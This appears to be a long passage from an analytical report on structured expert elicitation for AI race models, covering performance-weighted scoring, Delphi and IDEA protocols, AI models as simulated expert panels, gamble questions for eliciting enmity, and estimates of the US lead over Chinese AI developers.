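Scoring is worthwhile only if experts differ in skill, and they differ a great deal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. The best expert's calibration score in a study was on average (geometric mean) 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

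Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the same seeds that set the weights. That test favors performance weighting, because the weights were fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest. In a study with ten seeds, they trained on eight and tested on two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs of test seeds. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, the probability of it doing so in at least 26 studies would be only about 0.001.

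However, performance weights scored higher because they produced narrower ranges, not more reliable ones. The score multiplies calibration by information. The weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate. It is more dangerous for a race modeller, who often wants to know whether a range contains a threshold, such as the enmity of about 0.45 in the two-option example. If a narrower range wrongly excludes the threshold, the modeller will draw a firm conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

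Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and checked them against the missing seed. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng also found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke answer that removing one seed biases the test against weighting. Suppose one forecaster puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first forecaster appears four times as credible, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, which the tester then scores against the removed tail. This is a sound objection to Clemen's test, though it does not show that weighting works.

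Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who also co-wrote the OECD chapter, made the more basic criticism that a handful of seeds cannot measure expertise. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that they consider ten seeds too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that they calculate it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle the matter.

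The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Ten seed questions are enough to identify an expert whose 90% ranges miss six times out of ten, but too few to rank two competent experts, as the fall from 0.83 to 0.31 after a single changed answer illustrates. A race modeller could reasonably use seed scores to identify very poor estimators and still weight the others equally.

### Can a race have good seed questions?

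Seed scores help only if skill on the seeds carries over to the targets. Someone who predicts benchmark dates well may know nothing about what a government would risk. The invented seeds below are similar to some race inputs and very different from others.

| Race input | Possible seed question | Main difference from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a lead | How many months will pass between the first model to reach a named score and the first rival to match it? | Leaves out unreleased models |
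| Safety yield | By how much will a named safeguard cut successful attacks in a forthcoming test? | Concerns small harms, not disaster |
| Value of winning | What share of revenue will the first company to sell a new AI service have a year later? | Leaves out military and political power |
| Risk tolerance | Will a named company delay its next model after finding a safety problem? | The stakes and the risk are far smaller |

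AI specialists may remember past benchmark results, so seed questions about them may be a poor test of calibration. The organisers would do better to ask about events in the next few months. Fast progress helps, because new releases and test scores arrive often enough to score a panel before its answers are out of date.

A bigger problem is that the outcomes of seed questions about AI progress tend to be correlated. In a year when models improve faster than almost everyone expected, many benchmarks will be passed early, and an expert with sensible ranges could miss on most of ten seeds because of that one surprise. The standard calibration score treats the misses as independent evidence. In Calleo's simulations, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related seeds carried only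 as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more seeds of the same kind does not solve this. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set is worth no more than about 15 independent seeds. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven. Organisers can make a simple correction by using the effective number of seeds in the formula. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were worth only six, the first expert's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03, and the second expert's advantage would fall from about 460-fold to about 31-fold. Organisers can also draw seeds from subjects with different causes, such as chip exports, company revenue and safety tests.

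### Discussion can divide experts

Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note general agreement that structured groups reduce bias, but some disagreement about how best to elicit and combine their judgments. A small AI study shows what can go wrong when experts talk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance without an AI model at 25%. The experts then saw five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's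 chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve.

The organisers invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half on a private estimate, five on discussion and two and a half on revision. They put the criminals' chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

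The experts worked in two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. On the fourth puzzle, Group A's private estimates of 40%, 55% and 60% became 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion. Group B's estimates of 32% and 35% both became 33%. The discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25.

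Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of making real malware. Both arguments are reasonable, and an expert's final answer may have depended on which one their group happened to discuss. With so few people, the split could also be due to who was in each group. Either way, if the organisers had run only Group B under SHELF, they would probably have obtained a narrow distribution around 33% and no sign that other experts would put the chance near 60%.

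The pilot did not test whether junior experts followed senior ones. Baret and colleagues warn that badly managed discussion can produce groupthink, overconfidence and more extreme views. The danger is probably greater on a race panel, where a former minister or a laboratory's chief scientist might sit beside a doctoral student. In a group of six, anonymous estimates help less than they seem to, because people can often guess who gave the outlying answer. Delphi gives better protection, since its experts need never learn who else is on the panel.

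Serving officials may also be less free to answer than other experts. The malware pilot included staff from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the UK AI Security Institute. Its paper states that participants did not represent their employers, and it identifies them only by number alongside their estimates. This protection was adequate for questions about criminals, but it might not be for a question about how much risk of disaster an official's own government would accept, because an honest answer could disclose policy or weaken a negotiating position. Officials may also be free to give a number but not the classified reason for it, which would make Delphi's exchange of reasons much less useful. Cooke's method would leave a record of how well each official estimates, and Baret and colleagues note that performance weighting can alienate experts.

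### How much can a panel answer?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach from one step of an attack to a whole model of ransomware. (Lorenz and Fritz cite this study under Steve Barrett's name.) The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert. The experts followed IDEA and added written reasons, and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) led the discussion. The team reports that a process on this scale takes weeks or months.

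To save effort, the team skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Even so, human experts covered only one of the nine attack scenarios, and AI models with expert personas supplied the estimates for all nine. For a race model with twelve inputs, each under three assumptions about what rivals do, every expert would have to give 36 estimates. This is feasible only if the experts are willing to spend several days on it.

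The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The gap in agreement may exist partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. A panel estimating race inputs should still expect wider disagreement about the length of a lead or the size of the prize than about the chance of winning.

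Fatigue or inattention may explain why one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This test measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

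### A large Delphi study on AI risk

Delphi can reach far more people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for MIT's AI risk project. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November after seeing the group's anonymous results and reasons. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists national policymakers and staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants, so anonymous written rounds can attract officials.

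One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and release unsafe systems. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the average fell to 7%.

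Using these two averages as a race model's chances of disaster with and without safety work would be a mistake. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, whereas a disaster in most race models ruins every player. The study also left the measures unspecified, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, so the averages do not isolate the effect of any particular amount of safety work.

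The published interval of 12.0% to 21.6% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it would shrink if more experts with the same views took part. An elicited range should describe uncertainty about the risk itself, which is much wider here. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. They did not apply a consensus rule to these answers, and they say that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The individual distributions are more useful to a race modeller than the average.

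Delphi's later rounds also help only if experts use them to reconsider their answers. In the MIT study, the survey pre-filled experts' earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In OECD studies of AI capabilities that Baret and colleagues describe, experts met for three hours between the survey and an optional revision. Many said in the meeting how they would change their ratings, but none did so in the survey, so the recorded ratings no longer matched their opinions. Organisers can avoid this by having everyone answer again before the meeting ends, as the malware pilot did.

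### AI models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, who tried to remove the delay by replacing the experts with AI models. Each of their panels has five members, which all run on the same model but have different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The members give estimates and reasons, another AI agent summarises these without attribution, and the members answer again.

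Lorenz and Fritz first tested accuracy on the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model and the benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. The ranges were less dependable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases.

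This is strong evidence that the models can estimate a missing benchmark score, but the panels' estimates depended heavily on the agents being identified. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two benchmarks and fell to 0.30 on the third, BountyBench. Part of the original success on BountyBench came from identifying which of three types of task were harder. Within each type, the correlation averaged 0.71 even with full information.

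The accuracy tests also used a single round of answers, so they provide no evidence that Delphi's feedback makes AI panels more accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two rounds, feedback mainly increased agreement between personas on the same model. The average difference between these personas fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts.

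AI estimates were close to those of human experts in some comparisons but not in others. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points and Claude's by 12.8, but the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. A panel that agrees with one group of experts can therefore disagree with another. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, a different Claude model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under high warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm from the human experts.

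The length of a lead is the race input most like the benchmark tests, because it concerns named developers and a panel can study their earlier releases. Even there, AI panels may struggle at the frontier. On the benchmark CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see, which is always the position of the leader in an AI race.

Enmity and risk tolerance are much less like benchmark scores. Nobody has a table of the risks that ten governments would accept, so a tester can't hide one entry and check whether a model predicts it. Both inputs depend on intentions that leaders may conceal or may not have formed yet, and the models have learned about those intentions largely from public statements. Asking GPT-5.1 or Claude how much danger OpenAI or Anthropic would tolerate also creates a conflict of interest, since each model would be judging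 its own maker or a direct competitor. A correlation of 0.98 on benchmark scores should therefore hardly change a modeller's confidence in an AI panel's estimate of enmity.

AI panels still have practical uses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers using them to replace or supplement human experts, and there is much better support for using them as a supplement. An organiser can run an AI panel before the human one to find ambiguous questions, as happened with the ransom. An AI panel can also show how sensitive an estimate is to new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel ice-sheet observations made after the original study, its medians fell by 11 to 28%.

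### Choosing a protocol for each input

IDEA is the best default for race inputs because it lets experts clarify what "a lead" means without making them agree on its length, and it can handle a few dozen questions. The malware pilot suggests changing the protocol to use at least two separate groups and publish their answers from before and after discussion. If the groups' answers diverge during discussion, the modeller should run the race model with each group's answers. Whether and how to combine them is a separate decision.

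An elicitation about the length of a lead can include Cooke's seed questions, because suitable ones exist. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, so it makes sense to use it where the scores are informative. The organisers should report both the weighted and equally weighted ranges, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the weights.

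For risk tolerance, Delphi is the safer choice if serving officials take part, because they can answer in writing without having to meet. SHELF suits the few questions about how inputs depend on each other, because a facilitator can help experts notice when their answers conflict.

How long an estimate stays useful may depend more on the question's wording than on the protocol. In May 2024, the AI model GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles. By October 2025, when Murray and colleagues ran their latest simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55%. An estimate of the risk from "current models" would have gone out of date between those dates. The ransomware experts gave separate estimates for five levels of capability, so a modeller can switch to the next level's estimate as AI improves. Race questions can do the same by asking how long a lead would last once models can do a specified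 kind of research unaided, rather than how long it would last in 2027. The organisers would then have a clear reason to reconvene the panel when models passed the highest level.

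## What is winning worth to each side?

If an expert says that winning an AI race is worth twice as much as coming second, the modeller still needs to know how bad disaster is on the same scale. Suppose a player values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.5. If disaster is worth 0, the player's enmity is 0.5. If disaster is worth −9, its enmity is only 0.05, because a rival's safe victory is 0.5 worse than its own, while disaster is 10 worse.

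Enmity is the gap between a player's own victory and a rival's, divided by the gap between its own victory and disaster. With this formula, a modeller can put the prizes from different models on one scale:

| Model | Own safe victory | Rival's safe victory | Disaster | Equivalent enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | e |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W | −C | W/(1 + C) |
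| Gan | Π + B | B | 0 | Π/(Π + B) |

The last column's entries for Roussel's team and Gan are simple algebra and do not appear in the original papers.

### Why an estimate for one model misleads in another

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. It combines hostility between the two states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed at which victory turns into military power. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1, and it can be far above 1. An expert might think that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that losing control would be four times as bad as victory is good (C = 4). A modeller who used that W as the enmity in the older model would set enmity five times too high, because the equivalent value is 0.2.

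The states' choices depend on W and C only through this ratio. If two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings, each does better to pause when the other pauses, as long as enmity is below about 0.39. That requires a C of at least 1.6 if W is 1, or at least 0.8 if W is 0.7. Organisers who only want to predict a state's choice can therefore ask about enmity and skip the separate ranges for W and C.

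Gan's prize is commercial. Barring a catastrophe, each lab keeps B, and the winner also receives Π. At the baseline prize share of one half, Π is three times B, so the loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner gets. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.75, even if the labs don't dislike each other. With the other inputs fixed, the chance of catastrophe from racing rises from 49% at a prize share of 25% to 81% at a share of 75%.

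But this prize covers only the labs' own stakes, and Gan leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses a catastrophe would impose on anyone else. If a lab's leaders also care about avoiding disaster for its own sake, and value that at four times what the winner receives, their enmity falls from 0.75 to 0.15 even though the commercial prize is unchanged. A financial analyst could therefore estimate the prize share perfectly and still mislead someone modelling a government, or a lab whose leaders care about more than its market value.

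In some models, the size of the loss from a disaster doesn't affect a player's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. If either player's system causes a disaster, both suffer the same loss. That loss therefore appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out.

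Tan and Roussel's team disagree because they make different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In the Roussel team's model, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, so waiting offers no protection. Caution was similarly ineffective in the two-option example when one reckless developer was enough to bring the risk to its full level. An expert's estimate of C is useful only if a player's own caution can change the chance of disaster.

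### Whose opinion of the prize counts?

Players act on what they believe winning is worth, and they may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues make this point about how bad losing control would be, though their model treats that harm as an objective quantity. The defence analyst Karl Mueller goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than its actual effects or how close it is. For example, a government might attack a rival's data centres because it fears a weapon that could never work.

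To predict behaviour, a modeller needs experts who know the decision makers. AI engineers and military planners can estimate what a more capable system would do, but former officials, specialists in Chinese politics and people who have sat on a lab's board can better judge what leaders think it would do. The true value of winning still matters for deciding whether a race is worth running, and for guessing how leaders' opinions might change as they learn more.

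*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting to copy the technology and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private lab.

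If any of this is right, the two sides have different enmities, and a model that uses a single value for both would be wrong about at least one of them. Organisers should therefore ask about each side separately. They should also name the person or office they are asking about, because preferences can differ within a country. In the United States, for example, a president facing an election may value a visible lead more than the defence department does.

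Public statements are weak evidence of how much each side values winning. A lab's chief executive who calls the race decisive may be trying to raise money or discourage regulation, and a head of government may be trying to impress a rival. An expert who has watched the same people make decisions that required sacrifices can allow for these motives.

### A choice between a certainty and a gamble

Few people could say directly that a government's enmity is 0.6. Organisers can instead describe two options and ask which the government would prefer:

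- The rival safely builds AGI first, for certain.
- The government has a 40% chance of safely building it first and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

If the government is indifferent between the two options, they have the same value to it. Its own victory is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0, so a gamble with a 40% chance of victory is worth 0.4. The rival's victory, worth 1 − e, must also be worth 0.4, so the enmity, e, is 0.6. A government that would take the gamble only if the chance of success were at least 80% has an enmity of 0.2.

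The point of indifference is easier to find if the questions start with obvious choices, such as a 95% chance of success and then a 5% chance, and work inwards. Suppose a respondent accepts the gamble at 55% or above, refuses it at 30% or below, and cannot decide in between. Their enmity is then between 0.45 and 0.70. This interval shows where the respondent is undecided. It is not yet an elicited range, because it has no stated chance of containing the true value.

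An expert answering for somebody else can give probabilities instead. The organisers name a leader and ask how likely that leader would be to accept each gamble. A leader accepts when the chance of victory exceeds 1 − e, so each answer is also a statement about enmity. In this invented example, the expert is fairly unsure:

| Chance of victory in the gamble | Expert's probability that the leader accepts | Implied judgment |
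|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% chance that enmity is above 0.8 |
| 40% | 35% | 35% chance that enmity is above 0.6 |
| 60% | 70% | 70% chance that enmity is above 0.4 |
| 80% | 95% | 95% chance that enmity is above 0.2 |

The expert gives an 85% chance that enmity is between 0.2 and 0.8, with a median a little above 0.5. The threshold in the two-option example, about 0.45, is well inside that range.

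People often answer gamble questions inconsistently. One reason is that they give extra weight to certain outcomes, as psychologists have repeatedly found in choices about money. Organisers can test for this by halving the chances in both options, so that a choice between the rival's certain safe victory and a 40% chance of one's own becomes a choice between a 50% chance and a 20% chance, with disaster otherwise in each case. Someone who was indifferent before should still be indifferent. If they now prefer the chance of their own victory, and become indifferent only when it falls to 15%, their enmity appears to have risen from 0.6 to 0.7. This happens because the rival's victory is no longer certain, not because their opinion of the rival has changed.

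Responsibility also affects the answers, because taking the gamble means causing any disaster that follows, while declining it only means standing aside. Some respondents will refuse every gamble that could kill everyone, which implies an enmity of zero, and then support a policy that adds a few percentage points of the same risk. The organisers also need to describe "the rival's safe victory" in some detail, since one respondent may imagine worse terms of trade and another may imagine foreign rule.

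The gamble is also very different from any decision a government is likely to face, since nobody proposes a 60% chance of disaster. Asking how much added danger a player would accept for a better chance of winning would be closer to a real choice, but it would measure risk tolerance, which also depends on what the player expects its rivals to do.

Ranking questions are a good way to begin. Respondents rank their own side's victory, a rival's victory and disaster before they see any numbers. Someone who considers a rival's victory worse than disaster has an enmity above 1, and someone who would prefer the rival to win has an enmity below 0. The usual scale allows neither answer, and a gamble question might conceal both. The organisers can then ask whether going from disaster to a rival's victory is a bigger improvement than going from a rival's victory to one's own. If it is, enmity is below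 0.5.

A ratio question makes this more precise by asking how many times bigger one improvement is than the other. If the improvement from disaster to a rival's victory is r times the other improvement, then enmity is 1/(1 + r), so an expert who answers "four times" implies an enmity of 0.2. If the same expert gave 0.6 in the gamble, the organisers should show them both results and ask which they stand by. Race models weight payoffs by their probabilities, so in principle the gamble is the better match because it includes the player's attitude to risk. The ratio leaves that out, but people may find it easier to answer carefully. A large gap between the two results is a reason to widen the range.

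### How big is the first mover's advantage?

Experts' answers will depend heavily on what they think the winner gains. In Tan's view the gain is decisive, because AGI would speed up progress in every field, from research to weapons, so the second mover would lose its sovereignty and be left with a payoff of about zero. Some American politicians make similar claims. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the decisive advantage is an assumption of Tan's model, so the model's results are not evidence for it.

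In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed argument against the idea that leading in AI would bring a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities even after its own army has lost. To escape that threat, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. A defence would have to stop manoeuvring missiles and large numbers of decoys, and even then the opponent might smuggle bombs in.

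Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would give its owner little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

This is a strong reason to doubt that W is close to 1 for the United States and China, at least where W stands for conquest. It applies less well to smaller prizes. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. A large advantage in cyberattack and cyberdefence could also greatly help conventional forces for a time. Nuclear deterrence also does not protect a country's share of world trade or a company's market share.

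Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks that being first matters in some areas and hardly at all in others. In an interview for Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, he compares better models to faster cars. A racing driver needs a car that does 500 miles an hour, but for most people it would be no better than one that does 100. He thinks the second-best model may not be good enough for cybersecurity and military espionage but will be for most other purposes, and that users can switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude. Facebook users, by contrast, had to be where their friends were. Furman also denies that the race has a finish line, because countries will keep copying each other's advances. An expert who agrees with him would find it easier to estimate the value of a year's lead than the value of winning.

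CNAS reaches a similar conclusion about states. Building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a government would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control and wider political effects. A panel could use this as a checklist, so that one expert does not consider only weapons while another considers only growth. However, the organisers should leave out loss of control, because a race model already includes it under disaster.

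Other people value winning mainly because it stops a rival from dominating them. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe how the prospect of a sudden leap to superintelligence could make each state afraid of being overtaken. A state with this fear may have the same enmity as a state that wants to dominate, because enmity measures only how much worse a rival's victory would be than one's own.

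A fearful state and an ambitious state would respond very differently to an offer of mutual restraint. Suppose both have an enmity of 0.8, so that a rival's victory is worth 0.2. With even odds and a 15% risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51, to each of them. The fearful state values a lasting stalemate at 0.9 and would accept one, while the ambitious state values it at 0.4 and would rather race. A modeller studying agreements therefore needs a fourth outcome, in which nobody wins, and can use the same kind of gamble to find its value.

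### Spending as a measure of the prize

Since experts disagree so much, a modeller might prefer to look at what players pay to compete. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The commitments total more than $3 trillion and cover data centres, equipment, leases and energy. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

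The total is a poor measure even of what these companies would pay today. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of which last 30 years, and part of the rest is unrelated to data centres. The companies also report their commitments in different ways. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. If so, the total would overstate the true prize, though it would still be evidence of what executives believed.

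The larger problem is that spending reflects the total expected return, while a race model needs the difference between the returns from winning and losing. The five companies have committed an average of about $600 billion each. Suppose one of them has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects just to break even. It might expect to earn $600 billion from renting out its computers whoever wins, so that winning adds nothing, or it might expect $3 trillion if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its spending would be the same in both cases. Furman says in Sweet's interview that the companies' investments look like bets on a winner-take-most market, but he thinks it far from certain that AI will be one.

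Spending also doesn't show how losing the race compares with a disaster, so a modeller cannot calculate enmity from it. Companies spend shareholders' and lenders' money to earn commercial returns, whereas a government may care far more than Meta does about a rival's military use of AI and far less about which American company sells the most subscriptions. The trade a government gives up through export controls would be better evidence of how much it values winning, although those controls also serve other purposes.

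Safety policies come closer to the comparison a race model needs. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 stating that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. This suggests they would give up some safety to avoid falling behind. But the policies don't show how much the labs value winning, because a lab might also relax a safeguard if it thought that the safeguard did little good or that a less careful rival had already created most of the danger.

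## How long does a lead last?

A leading developer can slow down for safety and still win only if its lead outlasts the delay. Whether it does depends on three quantities that people often confuse. The size of the lead is how far ahead one developer is now, usually measured in months. Lead persistence is the chance that the current leader will still be ahead after a stated time. Lead growth is how fast the gap widens or narrows, and this rate could change once AI does much of the research that improves AI.

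A lead can be small and still persist. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months. Either fact alone could mislead a modeller, because the short gap might suggest that the leader could easily change, and the unbroken record might suggest that the United States could pause for a long time and stay ahead.

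### The American lead over China

Nearly all published figures compare the United States with China, and most of the people who publish them have some interest in the answer. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its work as part of an official effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before evaluating the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. It later published a similar study of another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

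*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a set of comments by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes an estimate from DeepSeek's technical paper of how far the company trails the frontier. DeepSeek benefits from looking close to the frontier, which makes its admission that it trails more believable. Two American estimates come from Sasha Baker of OpenAI and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, their companies' heads of national security policy, on the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Both companies sell the models in question and want Washington to act against Chinese copying. Neither guest explained how they arrived at a number.

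Other figures are gaps in test scores. Fortune (2026) and Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* (2026) report results from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes research for investors. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is from China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state. The newest estimate given in months is from Ahmed (2026), who points to export controls and a crackdown on copying in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

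| Date | Source | US lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | An index combining many benchmarks |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Blockport | 2.7% | Users' votes between pairs of answers |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, in CFR | 3 to 6 months | The developer's own estimate |
| May 2026 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Tests in five fields, some of them private |
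| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from 9% in May | Performance scores |
| July 2026 | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | Release dates of the American models it matched |
| Summer 2026 | Baker, OpenAI | About 6 months | "Best guess" |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra, Anthropic | 6 to 9 months | The company's view |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Around 3% | Performance scores |
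| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | A possible future gap |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of measure. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 alone range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task rises with θ − δ. It estimates every θ from the models' successes and failures, then converts it to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has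 an even chance of solving.

If American models gained those 460 points in about eight months, they improved by almost 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for each model, 28 points, equals about half a month of progress, while switching from DeepSeek's benchmarks to CAISI's changes the estimated lead by six months. Other indexes are less precise. Epoch AI gives the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval runs from below the score of GPT-5 (August 2025) to above that of GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The gap is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because an error in the scale would affect American scores too.

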